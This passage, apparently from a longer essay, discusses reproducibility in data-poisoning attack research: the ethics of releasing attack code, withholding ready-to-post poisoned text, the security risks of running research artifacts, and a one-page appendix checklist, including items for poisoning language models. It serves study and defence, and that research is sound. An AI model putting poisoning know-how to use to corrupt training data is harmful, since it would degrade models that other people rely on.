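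Language models may make checking less work. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) tests such tools against the labels that Olszewski and colleagues assigned by hand. The tools could warn authors about a missing package or instruction before publication, but they can't recover a step size that was recorded only in a file that has since been deleted.

### Does released attack code help attackers?

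The other objection, which applies especially to poisoning, is that complete instructions and working code may help people who want to corrupt real models. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that their tools could let an attacker make existing systems less fair, yet they released the code. They argue that the work raises awareness and encourages others to develop defences.

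Defenders need working attacks, because a defence that stops only a badly rebuilt attack gives false confidence. Withholding code also provides less protection if others can easily rewrite it, and AI agents have already rebuilt dozens of published attacks on language models. Releasing code is still risky, because code that runs at once can help people who lack the skill or patience to rebuild an attack, and many real systems take years to adopt a defence.

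An attacker can use any version of the attack that works and can try different step sizes until one does, but a replicator needs the version that produced the published number. The exact split, the seeds, the stopping rule and the outcome of each trial therefore help a replicator much more than an attacker, and authors can publish them even if they withhold the crafting code. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* similarly advises treating the parts of open research separately, because a team that can't share its data may still be able to share its code.

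There is little reason to withhold anything about an attack on German Credit. The data are public and old, and an attacker would still need a way to alter a real lender's training data. There is more reason to withhold poisoned text that is ready to post on websites where companies collect training data, because an attacker could use it without understanding the method. In that case, authors could publish the choices table and the scoring code, and give the poisons only to researchers who ask and explain their purpose.

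Restricting access means fewer people can check the result. Two papers in the 2023 study shared their data only with the conference's evaluation committee because the data described real users. Olszewski and colleagues had to leave both out when they checked the committee's badges.

Released code can also endanger the people who run it. Research on artifact evaluation has dealt mainly with reproducibility and ease of use, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes the artifacts' security risks as largely unexplored. Rani and Rossow used automatic tools to examine 509 artifacts from leading security conferences. After removing false alarms, they judged that 41.6% of the common warnings (not of the artifacts) pointed to potential security problems in practical use. This is a good reason to run unfamiliar attack code on an isolated machine without passwords or private data.

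### What original authors can state in a page

Authors can settle most of these questions in one page of an appendix. For a poisoning attack, the page should cover:

- the data: the exact file and version, the row numbers of each split, the order of the preprocessing steps, and the meaning of each label and group code
- the crafting: how the program picks its starting points, the optimiser, the step size, the number of steps, which step supplies the final poisons, and how the program enforces the limits
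- the victim: where any pre-trained network comes from, which layers the victim trains, the optimiser and its schedule, the batch size, the number of updates, augmentation, regularisation and any filter
- the score: the definition of success, the number of trials, what changes between them, and the result without poisons
- the rival attacks: the same details for each one, and how much tuning it received

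For an attack on a language model, the page should also list the position of the poisons in the training data, the source of the clean examples, the sampling temperature, and the exact version and instructions of any model that judges the answers.

A version for the fairness attack on German Credit might look like this, with invented values:

> We use the file with the original categories and give each category its own column. splits.csv lists the 800 training and 200 test rows for each of 20 runs. We rescale the columns using clean training rows only. The label +1 means good credit. Men (codes A91, A93 and A94) are the advantaged group and have z = 1; women have z = 0. The accuracy term is an average over the test people. The step size is 0.01 and the regularisation strength is 0.09. The slab filter keeps 95% of each class, and the victim trains on the filtered data. We run 2,000 passes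 and keep the poisons with the highest attack loss. Each run uses a new split and two new starting points. The curves show averages over the 20 runs, with bars of one standard error.

This example takes less than half a page. Most of its values are already in the program's settings, so the authors can copy them while the project is still fresh. They should then ask someone outside the team to rebuild one result from the page without looking at the code. Before publication, they should add every detail that person had to ask about.
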